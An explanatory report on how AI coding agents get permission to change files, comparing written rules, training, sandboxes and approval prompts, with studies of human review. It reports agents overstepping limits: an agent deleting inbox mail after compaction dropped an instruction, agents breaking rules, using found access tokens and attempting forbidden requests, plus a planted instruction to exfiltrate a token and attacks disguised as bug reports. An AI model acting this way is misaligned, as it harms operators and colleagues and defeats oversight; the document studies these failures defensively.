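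The agent could resolve this by asking one question, such as "Delete these nine local branches, all merged?" Answering would take the operator a few seconds, and the exchange would meet the first three conditions for consent, and the fourth until the command runs.

"Clean up the PR" is harder to interpret. A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Cleaning it up could mean rewriting the description, removing leftover test code, fixing the formatting, or combining a dozen messy commits into one. If those commits are already on the server, combining them normally requires a force push, which replaces the server's version of the branch's history and can discard commits that colleagues have added.

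An operator may ask for a result that requires a force push without having thought about the force push. If they knew that two colleagues had been working on the branch, they might choose to leave the commits messy. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes identified the danger in such a case but wrongly treated the request as permission. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "you can force-push" does not clear a block unless the operator also names the branch. The approval then covers one force push unless the operator says that it applies to later ones too.

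A vague request can reasonably cover ordinary, reversible steps, because the operator loses little if the agent guesses wrong. For example, "Tidy this folder" authorises looking through the folder and suggesting an arrangement, and probably renaming or moving files in ways that the operator can easily reverse. It does not authorise emptying the subfolder called "old", even if the agent is right that nobody has opened it for years. For a step that the operator can't reverse, or that affects other people, the agent needs an instruction that specifies the step and its target.

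### Opening a folder and deleting its contents

Being able to change a file is different from being authorised to change it. An employer who gives an accountant a key to the filing room, for example, has not authorised the accountant to shred the files. Microsoft makes this distinction in its instructions for a different agent, which investigates and fixes faults. Permissions determine whether that agent can reach a resource, run modes determine whether it must ask before acting, and the agent must satisfy both.

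File permissions often combine reading files with changing them. An agent that summarises documents needs only to read them, and one that corrects spelling also needs to write, but neither needs to delete anything. Microsoft describes agents' access to the six Windows folders as "read and write" together, so a user who allows it to let an agent find a photograph also lets the agent overwrite one. Microsoft said in October 2025 that its agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps, but that wording does not guarantee that the agent will ask.

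Products can separate permission to edit files from permission to delete them. Cursor can block automatic deletion while letting the agent edit freely within a workspace, whereas Claude Code's accept-edits mode covers both with one permission. But an agent that can't delete a file automatically can still destroy its contents by overwriting them, so permission to edit is safe only to the extent that the operator can recover the earlier version.

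### Ask every time, or agree once

There are two reasonable views of what an agent owes the operator before it changes a file.

One view is that an agent should ask before every change. The operator owns the files, or at least answers for them, and knows things about them that no model can learn by reading them, such as which draft the client signed or which spreadsheet has no other copy. On this view, even a good undo function can't replace consent, because the operator has to notice a change before reversing it. One of Microsoft's stated goals for Windows is that users approve all requests for their data "as well as actions taken". Some experienced users want the same. One person who objected to Cursor's ticked box wrote that he chose the stricter mode because he wanted tight control over terminal commands.

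The other view is that the operator should agree once to a scope, such as a project folder, and rely on recovery if something goes wrong inside it. People delegate tasks so they don't have to attend to each step. OpenAI argues that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for routine authorisations. Constant requests may also make each approval less meaningful if people stop reading what they approve.

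Zhong and colleagues give the strongest argument for asking operators to agree once, after the work is finished. An operator who answers a prompt has to predict what a command will do, whereas an operator who reviews the finished work can see which files changed. The later decision is better informed, and the operator has fewer decisions to make. It still counts as consent in their own file system, which holds changes back for review, because the operator decides before anything permanent happens. Most of the products in the table write to the real files straight away, so an operator who reviews the result is deciding whether to repair changes already made.

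Designers who want an agent to ask before every change need to design its prompts carefully. Each prompt should show which files will change and what will be lost. The agent should treat deletion and overwriting as serious, and silence as a refusal. Prompts must also be rare enough that people keep reading them. Such an agent can't usefully work overnight, because nobody will be there to answer.

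If an operator consents once to a whole job instead of approving each change, the work of oversight moves to before and after the job. Someone has to keep the agent inside the agreed folder, keep a copy of the folder where the agent can't reach it, and leave time for a review at the end. The agent still has to ask before each action that restoring the copy can't undo.

Agreeing once seems the better choice for a programmer whose project is under version control, with recent work committed and a second copy elsewhere. The case for it is much weaker for an office worker who keeps contracts in Documents with no earlier versions. Of the products in the table, only Codex is documented as checking for this kind of difference before it recommends a setting. It checks only whether the folder has version control, so the operator still has to find out whether the latest work is committed.

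## Setting limits: instructions, training and enforced boundaries

An operator who approves an agent's access to a folder once, instead of approving each change, needs a way to keep the agent in that folder. The operator can put the limit in written instructions, rely on the supplier having trained the model to respect limits, or use software to block access outside the folder. Instructions and training work only as long as the model complies, so only the software block gives the operator a control right. But many operators will start with an instruction, because it takes one sentence to write and an enforced boundary can take an afternoon to set up.

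### Written instructions

Operators can type a limit into the conversation or put it in a rules file, a page of plain-language instructions in the project folder, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The harness adds the file's text to the model's input, but everything else in the conversation also affects whether the model follows it.

Written instructions do affect what an agent does. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites a review in which deleting one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But someone who writes a rule in an instruction file can't tell from the file whether anything besides the model will enforce it. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions for Claude Code, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules, and estimated how many of them Claude Code's own settings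 could enforce without extra programming. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. The estimate was 4.4% of the rules on a strict reading and about 16% on the loosest.

The settings can match a command or a location, but they can't inspect a file's contents or take account of circumstances. They can enforce "Do not run rails credentials", which names a command, but not "Never commit secrets or tokens", which depends on what a file contains. Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects are new and obscure, so the percentages are rough. The finding is still fairly encouraging for an operator who mainly wants to keep an agent away from certain files, because software can enforce "no access to the clients folder" even though it can't enforce "be careful with client data".

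In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a rules file directly with an enforced boundary. With approval prompts turned off, Claude Code worked on twenty small programming projects, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on about twelve each. Each project had three versions: one with no rules file, one with a 278-word rules file, and one with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule.

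All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations to cross a line:

- A service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have done the job.
- The agent's own credential didn't work, but a more powerful one was lying around, along with a route that destroyed data.
- A planted instruction told the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A file recommended a software package that Dhuri had invented.

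In these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the line in question. Each version had 15 runs per temptation. For comparison, Dhuri placed a "gate" in front of the simulated service used in the first three temptations. The gate was a filter with no model in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

Agents attempted forbidden actions in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every one. However, because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was always on when the agents had the rules file or no file. The experiment therefore can't show whether the file changes what an agent does at a boundary, and it gives no overall rate of compliance. When agents had the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused them in three.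 One result hints that the rules file helped. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found. It tried to use one in only a single run with the file, and the gate stopped it.

Dhuri found a clearer effect when rules were ambiguous. One line in the rules file required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, while another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the safeguard to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and scored the results alone, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other rules files. Still, an operator can't rely on a limit that different agents apply differently.

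Dhuri also cites another study, *ContextCov*, which measured compliance directly. Compliance was 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt and 88.3% when software outside the model checked them.

### How an instruction drops out of a long session

In context compaction, a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. The summary therefore tends to keep the current task and the latest results, and can easily leave out a restriction given an hour earlier.

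In an account reproduced by Willison (2026), Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* identifies as Meta's AI alignment director, described how an agent called OpenClaw lost her instruction. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, the instruction disappeared, and the agent began deleting. A trial on a small sample can't reveal this failure, because the sample never fills the model's context.

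In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect in 1,323 simulated sessions with seven models. Most sessions began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions on average, with rates ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary dropped it.

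These rates are not forecasts for ordinary work, because Chen kept the summaries very short and always followed them with a tempting request, and most of the rules concerned emails, purchases and databases rather than files. With a limit of 300 words, 12% of summaries omitted the rule, compared with 77% with a limit of 15 words.

The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing text that many harnesses keep intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. Chen proposes that the harness put the rule back after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in the main test.

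*TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, found that compaction occurred at least once in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions. Operators are probably least willing to sit through these sessions because they are the longest.

The operator is unlikely to notice that the agent has lost a rule. Often the first sign is a change to a file that the agent should have left alone. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found only one, Gemini CLI, that checks its summaries for lost information. An operator can ask the agent to repeat the rule before a risky step. If the agent can't, it has lost the rule, but an agent that can repeat a rule may still break it.

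### What training adds

Suppliers also train models to avoid destructive and unauthorised actions, so a model may refuse or request confirmation even when nobody has given it a rule. Training persists throughout a long session, whereas an instruction can be lost. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but raised violations by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen attributes the difference to training.

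That explanation is plausible, and it also shows a limit of training. Although a model can learn that wiping a live database is usually wrong, it can't learn in advance that a particular office closes its ledger on the fifth of the month and that nobody may change it afterwards.

In Dhuri's test with the data-destroying route, agents asked a person before going further in 11 of 15 runs without the rules file and in 8 of 15 with it, so the file apparently wasn't what made them ask. The cause may have been the model's training or instructions built into the harness, but the experiment can't separate the two. Dhuri also cites *IssueTrojanBench*, a test in which attackers' requests were disguised as ordinary bug reports. Almost all the refusals came from the models rather than the harnesses, but 66.5% of the malicious requests got past both.

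Even a well-trained model occasionally takes a bad action, and long jobs give it many chances to do so. Suppose one tool call in a thousand goes beyond what the operator authorised, and the calls are independent. A job with two hundred calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one unauthorised action. An operator who runs one such job every working day should expect an unauthorised action about once a week.

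Operators may not know which model's training they are relying on. Dhuri planned to test Codex CLI with one model but never set it, and later found from the session files that the product had used another. In 62 cases, Gemini CLI recorded two different models within a single step. If the model changes, the operator's past experience of its good behaviour may no longer apply, and the agent may stop refusing actions it used to refuse.

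### Rules on commands

A rule on commands is the weakest limit that software enforces. The model can't override the rule once a command matches it, but the harness checks only the command's text, and the operator cares about its effect. A list of forbidden commands is never complete, because other commands can have the same effects. The same command can also do different things at different times. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, a command named as a routine check for coding errors also deleted source files. The harness could have detected this from the text only if it could predict everything the program would do.

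Longer lists don't solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex ships with 120 command rules and VS Code's Copilot with 122, each set implemented in several thousand lines of code. They still traced 52 of their 290 reports to filters that couldn't detect a command's effect.

Permitting a few commands and refusing the rest works better than blocking a list of dangerous ones, because the system then refuses any command that nobody thought of. But the list of permitted commands has to be narrow. If it includes a general-purpose programming language, the agent can do almost anything by writing a program.

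Command rules are still useful for catching ordinary mistakes and for actions that have one usual form, such as publishing a package. Operators can check the harness's record to see how well the rules are working. If the harness blocked a command and the agent then immediately used a different one to the same effect, the rule did not protect the file.

### Rules on files, sandboxes and separate accounts

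How well a rule on a file path protects the file depends on which program enforces it. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a shell command got around a rule that covered only the harness's own tools. If the operating system enforces the rule, it checks every attempt to open or change the file, whichever program makes it.

A sandbox applies a set of such rules to a program and everything it starts, so an agent can't escape the restrictions just by running a script. A typical sandbox for an agent makes most of the disk read-only, leaves a working folder and some temporary space writable, and allows network connections only to approved addresses.

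A separate account goes further, because the agent starts with its own access rather than the operator's. Microsoft planned its Windows agent accounts this way, and people can at any time revoke access they have given. But during the preview, the agent could also reach whatever was open to all accounts on the machine. A separate account therefore doesn't protect other people's files if they are already open to everyone, as they may well be on an old office computer.

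None of these boundaries protects the files inside them, and the agent's changes there can later affect things outside the sandbox. Docker warns that when a person commits the work or opens the project, build scripts and some other project files run automatically with that person's privileges. A spreadsheet with macros could cause the same problem in an office. Docker advises people to treat files from the sandbox like work from an untrusted contributor and review them before use.

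An operator soon notices a boundary that is too tight, because the agent reports errors or takes longer, but one that is too loose is much harder to notice because everything works.

### Why people switch off a tight sandbox

In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed. Blocked work included software tests, builds and programs that needed the graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, some harnesses offer to run it again outside. After enough of these offers, the operator may turn the sandbox off, which removes its protection from every file.

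Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much enforced limits cost. They gave 12 combinations of model and harness the same 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction:

1. The agent had full administrator privileges, an open network and a writable disk.
2. The agent lost its administrator privileges.
3. The agent also had a read-only disk outside a few folders, a list of 205 permitted internet domains, and a tighter lock on its privileges.

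The test measures how well agents finish the task under a policy that the operating system enforces, so it doesn't grade them on whether they choose to respect that policy.

At the strictest level, every combination's success rate fell, by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and its cost per task rose, by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5). Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy, but average success on the other 82 also fell, from 72.5% to 65.1%.

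File limits probably reduce success less than those averages suggest. Removing administrator privileges alone brought success down to 66.9%, and adding all the other restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points. An agent that prepares reports shouldn't need those privileges. File restrictions also blocked agents less often than the others did. Of 2,051 runs with complete records at the strictest level, 500 had a network request refused and only 158 had a file change refused. The policy let agents read nearly everything, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much success would fall if they couldn't read private files.

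The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. They usually looked for another way to finish, for example by rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code. These workarounds stayed within the policy and mainly added time and expense. But an equally persistent agent will also tend to find the gaps in a list of forbidden commands, even without hostile intent.

An operator whose sandbox keeps blocking work should find out which restriction is causing the problem. Permitting one more download site or folder leaves the other restrictions in place.

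### Permission path by path

Many existing sandboxes require the operator to predict everything the agent will need, which makes it harder to set a tight boundary. With Docker, for example, the operator sets what the agent can see when creating the container, and must recreate the container to add a folder.

YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the operator set any file or folder to "allow", "read-only", "deny", "ask" or "write-ask", which permits reading but asks before a change. A file without its own rule follows that of the nearest folder above it. When a program tries to access a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the operator the path, the kind of access and the program's name. The operator can answer for that request only or turn the answer into a rule, and can change the rule later. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses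 access. It also rejects the agent's attempts to change the rules or answer its own requests.

Allowing single exceptions removes much of the pressure to switch the boundary off, because an unforeseen need no longer forces a choice between failure and no protection. A specific question such as "May this program read the exchange-rate table?" is also easier to answer than a request to rerun a long command outside the sandbox, because the specific question makes clear what is at stake.

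In a test with 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded in 99% and needed an average of 0.4 answers per task. Claude Code alone succeeded in 98% and needed 0.9. Codex also needed only 0.4, but its questions were about whether to leave the sandbox. A program answered yes to every question, so the test shows that YoloFS asks fewer questions than most products but doesn't measure how well people answer them. In a job that runs overnight, YoloFS can help only by refusing whatever the operator hasn't already decided.

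### An accounts clerk's agent

Suppose an accounts clerk wants an agent to prepare monthly reports. The agent may read the ledger folder and write to the reports folder, but may not access anything else.

The administrator creates a separate, non-administrator account for the agent and gives it permission to read the ledger folder and to read and write in the reports folder. Both folders should be outside Documents, Desktop and the other personal folders. Windows treats those as a group, so the clerk would have to give the agent access to all of them to share just the two it needs. The administrator also checks that the agent's account can't open other shared folders on the machine or the office network.

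In practice, "nothing else" means no other business or personal files, because the agent has to read its own program files and write temporary ones. Unless the model runs on the clerk's machine, the agent also has to send what it reads in the ledger to its supplier's server. File permissions can't prevent that, though the administrator can block other network addresses. The agent's account shouldn't hold the password to the accounting system, since the agent could then change the ledger through that system without touching the folder.

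Permission to write to the reports folder includes permission to overwrite last month's report, so the clerk should move finished reports somewhere the agent can't reach.

A written instruction is still worth including. It tells the agent where to put its work, which may save it from trying things that will fail. But suppose the agent finds what looks like a typing error in the ledger and tries to fix it. The outcome depends on which limit is in place:

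| Limit | What happens to the ledger | How the clerk would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A written instruction | The agent may leave the entry alone or change it | By comparing the ledger with an earlier copy |
| The model's training | The same, and the answer may change with the model | By comparing the ledger with an earlier copy |
| A rule on commands | The harness stops the commands it recognises | A refusal in the harness's record, perhaps followed by another attempt |
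| A harness rule on the folder | The harness stops its own editing tool, but a script may get through | The same |
| The agent's separate account | The operating system refuses the change, whichever program attempts it | An error in the record and an unchanged ledger |

The account would also deal with the problem behind the September deletion, when a script followed linked folders to live files. If a link in the reports folder pointed to the ledger, the operating system would still check the agent's permissions for the ledger itself.

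If the agent later needs a list of exchange rates from another folder, the administrator can let it read that one file. The clerk may be tempted to run the agent under their own account just once, which would let the agent open everything the clerk can and change the ledger.

### Checking the boundary with dummy files

Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tested that their restrictions blocked forbidden actions and some likely workarounds, and that permitted work still succeeded. If a required test failed, the agent didn't start. An office can run a simpler version in a few minutes with disposable files. The check should never use real files or try to delete a real folder, because Guillemot lost his home directory when a safety test used a real location.

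1. Create three test folders: a ledger, a reports folder and a private folder. Give the first two the same permissions as the real ones, and set the third like the clerk's other files. Put a small text file with a known sentence in each.
2. Working from the agent's account, with the same sandbox and settings, read the test ledger and save a new file in the test reports folder. Both should work. If they don't, somebody will eventually loosen the boundary in a hurry.
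3. Try to add a word to the test ledger and to open the private file. Both should fail with an error from the operating system.
4. Repeat the attempts through the agent, once with its editing tool and once with a short script, because a rule may cover one and not the other.
5. Return to the clerk's account and open the files. The ledger and private files should contain exactly what they did before.

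If the agent declines to try, the boundary hasn't passed the test, because the model refused before the operating system had to block anything. This is why the third step doesn't involve the agent.

The test folders can't reveal a mistake in the real folders' permissions, so the administrator should compare the two sets of permissions directly. The check is also worth repeating whenever someone updates the agent, changes its settings or moves either folder.

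## How well people review an agent's requests

An enforced boundary can keep an accounts agent out of the ledger, but it can't be used to check whether the agent is about to overwrite the right report. Many set-ups leave that check to the operator, through approval prompts. A prompt protects the file only if the operator refuses harmful requests, and in the largest experiment on this question, people usually approved them.

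### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

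The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). Their miss rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through, was therefore 86.4%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the person alone stopped 6. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through | Total |
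|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person let it through | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. People stopped only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%), so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an increase of about half a percentage point.

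The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### How much weight the result can bear

With 1,053 participants, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. The study's set-up raises more serious doubts. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to justify a change to its own product. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also describes the participants as "professional testers" in the text and as developers in a chart, so their programming experience is unclear.

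The testers were also working on projects that weren't theirs, so they could reasonably have assumed that the prepared environment was disposable and that the vendor mainly wanted the tasks finished. People with their own unfinished work in the folder would probably read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare.

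The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points in the sessions. If it didn't, the people who had already answered fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

There is also no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands. A reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but stop the agent from doing any work, so a fair comparison of people with the classifier needs to count both dangerous commands approved and harmless commands refused.

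Some features of the study probably made the testers do better than operators would at work. They knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was visible in the command itself, which often isn't true of real accidents. So the true rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%, and it surely varies with the person and the job. It would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

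No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) still lists controlled experiments on the timing and content of approval requests as future work. The closest study is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

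The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-bounds actions, far more than the results from Anthropic's testers would suggest. They also refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Their prompts described each action in plain language, and supervising was their only job. They reviewed only 18 requests, seven of them out of bounds, which would help keep reviewers alert. Even so, 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion.

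The 59.6% doesn't measure attention alone, since a person may knowingly accept an extra they never asked for. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some presumably liked the idea. Only 7 approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

Another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which kept their right to decide but postponed the decision. When the prompt came, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is a little uncertain.

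### What people do in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of approval prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of automated review for coding agents, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. The planted command was useful because the researchers knew the right answer.

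The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that users can say no. Plans are written in ordinary sentences, and users see them before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the task.

Many operators never see a prompt for the riskiest kind of request, because a broad standing rule already permits it. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. An operator with a standing rule effectively has a catch rate of zero for the commands it covers.

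Many developers who carefully review the code that agents write still often approve some types of action without close review, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026). The survey asked about seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, and the difference between them and the other developers could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete a folder without leaving any trace in the code.

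Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative. Still, employers shouldn't expect telling staff about past accidents to fix careless review.

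Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

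This comparison may not confirm the experiment's result, because nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. An engineer who works on a live database has good reason to keep manual approval, and also more opportunity to do serious damage. The percentages also depend on how many other sessions the safety systems flagged. If, hypothetically, each mode produced 6 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't rule this out. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that manual approval is obviously safer.

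### Why people approve harmful requests

The usual explanation for poor review is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Fatigue could explain why review gets worse over long sessions, but it can't be the main cause of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, probably accounts for some of the rest. It grows when the system is usually right. Operators also bring habits from earlier sessions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments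 per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

Better code from the agents would explain the rise in approvals just as well, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months. The study covered reviews of finished work, which allow more time than a prompt in the middle of a job, so it only suggests how people respond to such prompts.

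People also wait for a sign of trouble before they look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. People readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. In an interview beforehand, one user admitted to not reading much of what the agent does "unless it is not working". An approval prompt appears before anything has stopped working, so it gives such a user no reason to look closer.

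The prompt itself normally shows a command and not its effect, as in the `python3 setup.py` example from Zhong and colleagues. *Shall We Approve?* tested this kind of ambiguity with pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical, but a tool in the project was harmful in one and harmless in the other. Automated approvers that read only the text blocked both tasks in a pair alike. A person who sees only the text has no better basis for telling them apart.

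Poor prompts can't explain the result with the 1,053 testers, because those commands were clearly dangerous as written. Such prompts do cause misses beyond those caused by inattention, and they are somewhat easier to fix. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data without a close look. This may be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs, but a diff does give the reviewer something concrete to check.

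In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval prompts make it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and they warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. That is a good argument against offering "don't ask again" to someone who has just approved the same thing ten times.

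### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the effect outlasts short-term fatigue. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. An accountant who has let an agent reconcile the books for two years may no longer recognise a wrong entry, even when paying close attention.

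They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppliers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and train later models on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make reviewers even less careful.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, essay writing and people's own reports. No study it cites tracks the same people over years of supervising agents. Anthropic's experiment doesn't fill that gap, because it found a decline within a session, and a night's sleep might restore the lost attention. Yu and colleagues' data cover about seven months at most and measure habits rather than skill. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the claim about practice is more convincing because people lose most skills that they stop using.

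Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments.** The operator writes down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what assumption the approval depends on.
- **Fewer, better decisions.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring the reviewer.** The employer tracks whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
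- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying job without the agent.
- **Breaks and rotation.** Several people share the supervision of long or risky jobs.
- **Roles.** The person who approves an action shouldn't be the one who gains from it, and nobody should face output targets that punish careful reading.

The first two can work against each other. An extra question may make someone think before deleting a client's folder, but asking it before every edit would teach them to type anything into the box. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down, and that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. Separating roles is hardest for a freelancer, who has nobody else to approve requests.

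Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can be trusted more than they deserve, and take attention that users are already running out of. The third is that models will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to watch them. They reply that no one has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now.

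The reply about search engines is only partly persuasive. People do adapt, but many Claude Code users have adapted by approving requests without reading them. The reply to the second objection is stronger, but it also applies to the paper's own proposals, because a reflective question depends on attention too. Breaks, rotation and planted errors are more robust because they don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

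### When asking is worth it

Even an unreliable reviewer is sometimes worth asking. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if the harm happens.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and the occasional refusal of a harmless action.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p × L*. If it asks, the reviewer removes a fraction *q* of that loss, so the expected total is (1 − *q*) × *p × L* + *c*. Asking is the cheaper choice when

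*q × p × L* > *c*.

In the following example, one action in a hundred is harmful (*p* = 0.01), each prompt takes the operator fifteen seconds, and *q* = 0.136. Only the value of *q* comes from an experiment; the other two values are assumptions.

| Harm | Loss if it happens | Expected saving from asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent spoils a spreadsheet that has a safe copy | 10 minutes to restore it | 0.8 seconds | 15 seconds | No |
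| The agent deletes the only copy of a set of contracts | 200 hours to reconstruct them | 16 minutes | 15 seconds | Yes |

With these numbers, asking becomes worthwhile when the possible loss reaches about three hours of work. A perfect reviewer would lower that threshold to 25 minutes. It would rise to more than eight hours at the 5% catch rate that Anthropic found after 50 prompts.

Asking about the contracts is worthwhile, but it reduces the expected loss only from two hours to about an hour and 44 minutes. Making a copy that the agent can't reach would reduce it far more, because the second row of the table would then resemble the first. A prompt makes most sense for a loss that no copy could repair, such as sending the contracts to the wrong person.

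The estimate of *L* should also include losses to other people. The operator spends the fifteen seconds, but a client or colleague may bear the loss. An operator who counts only their own losses will have the agent ask too rarely.

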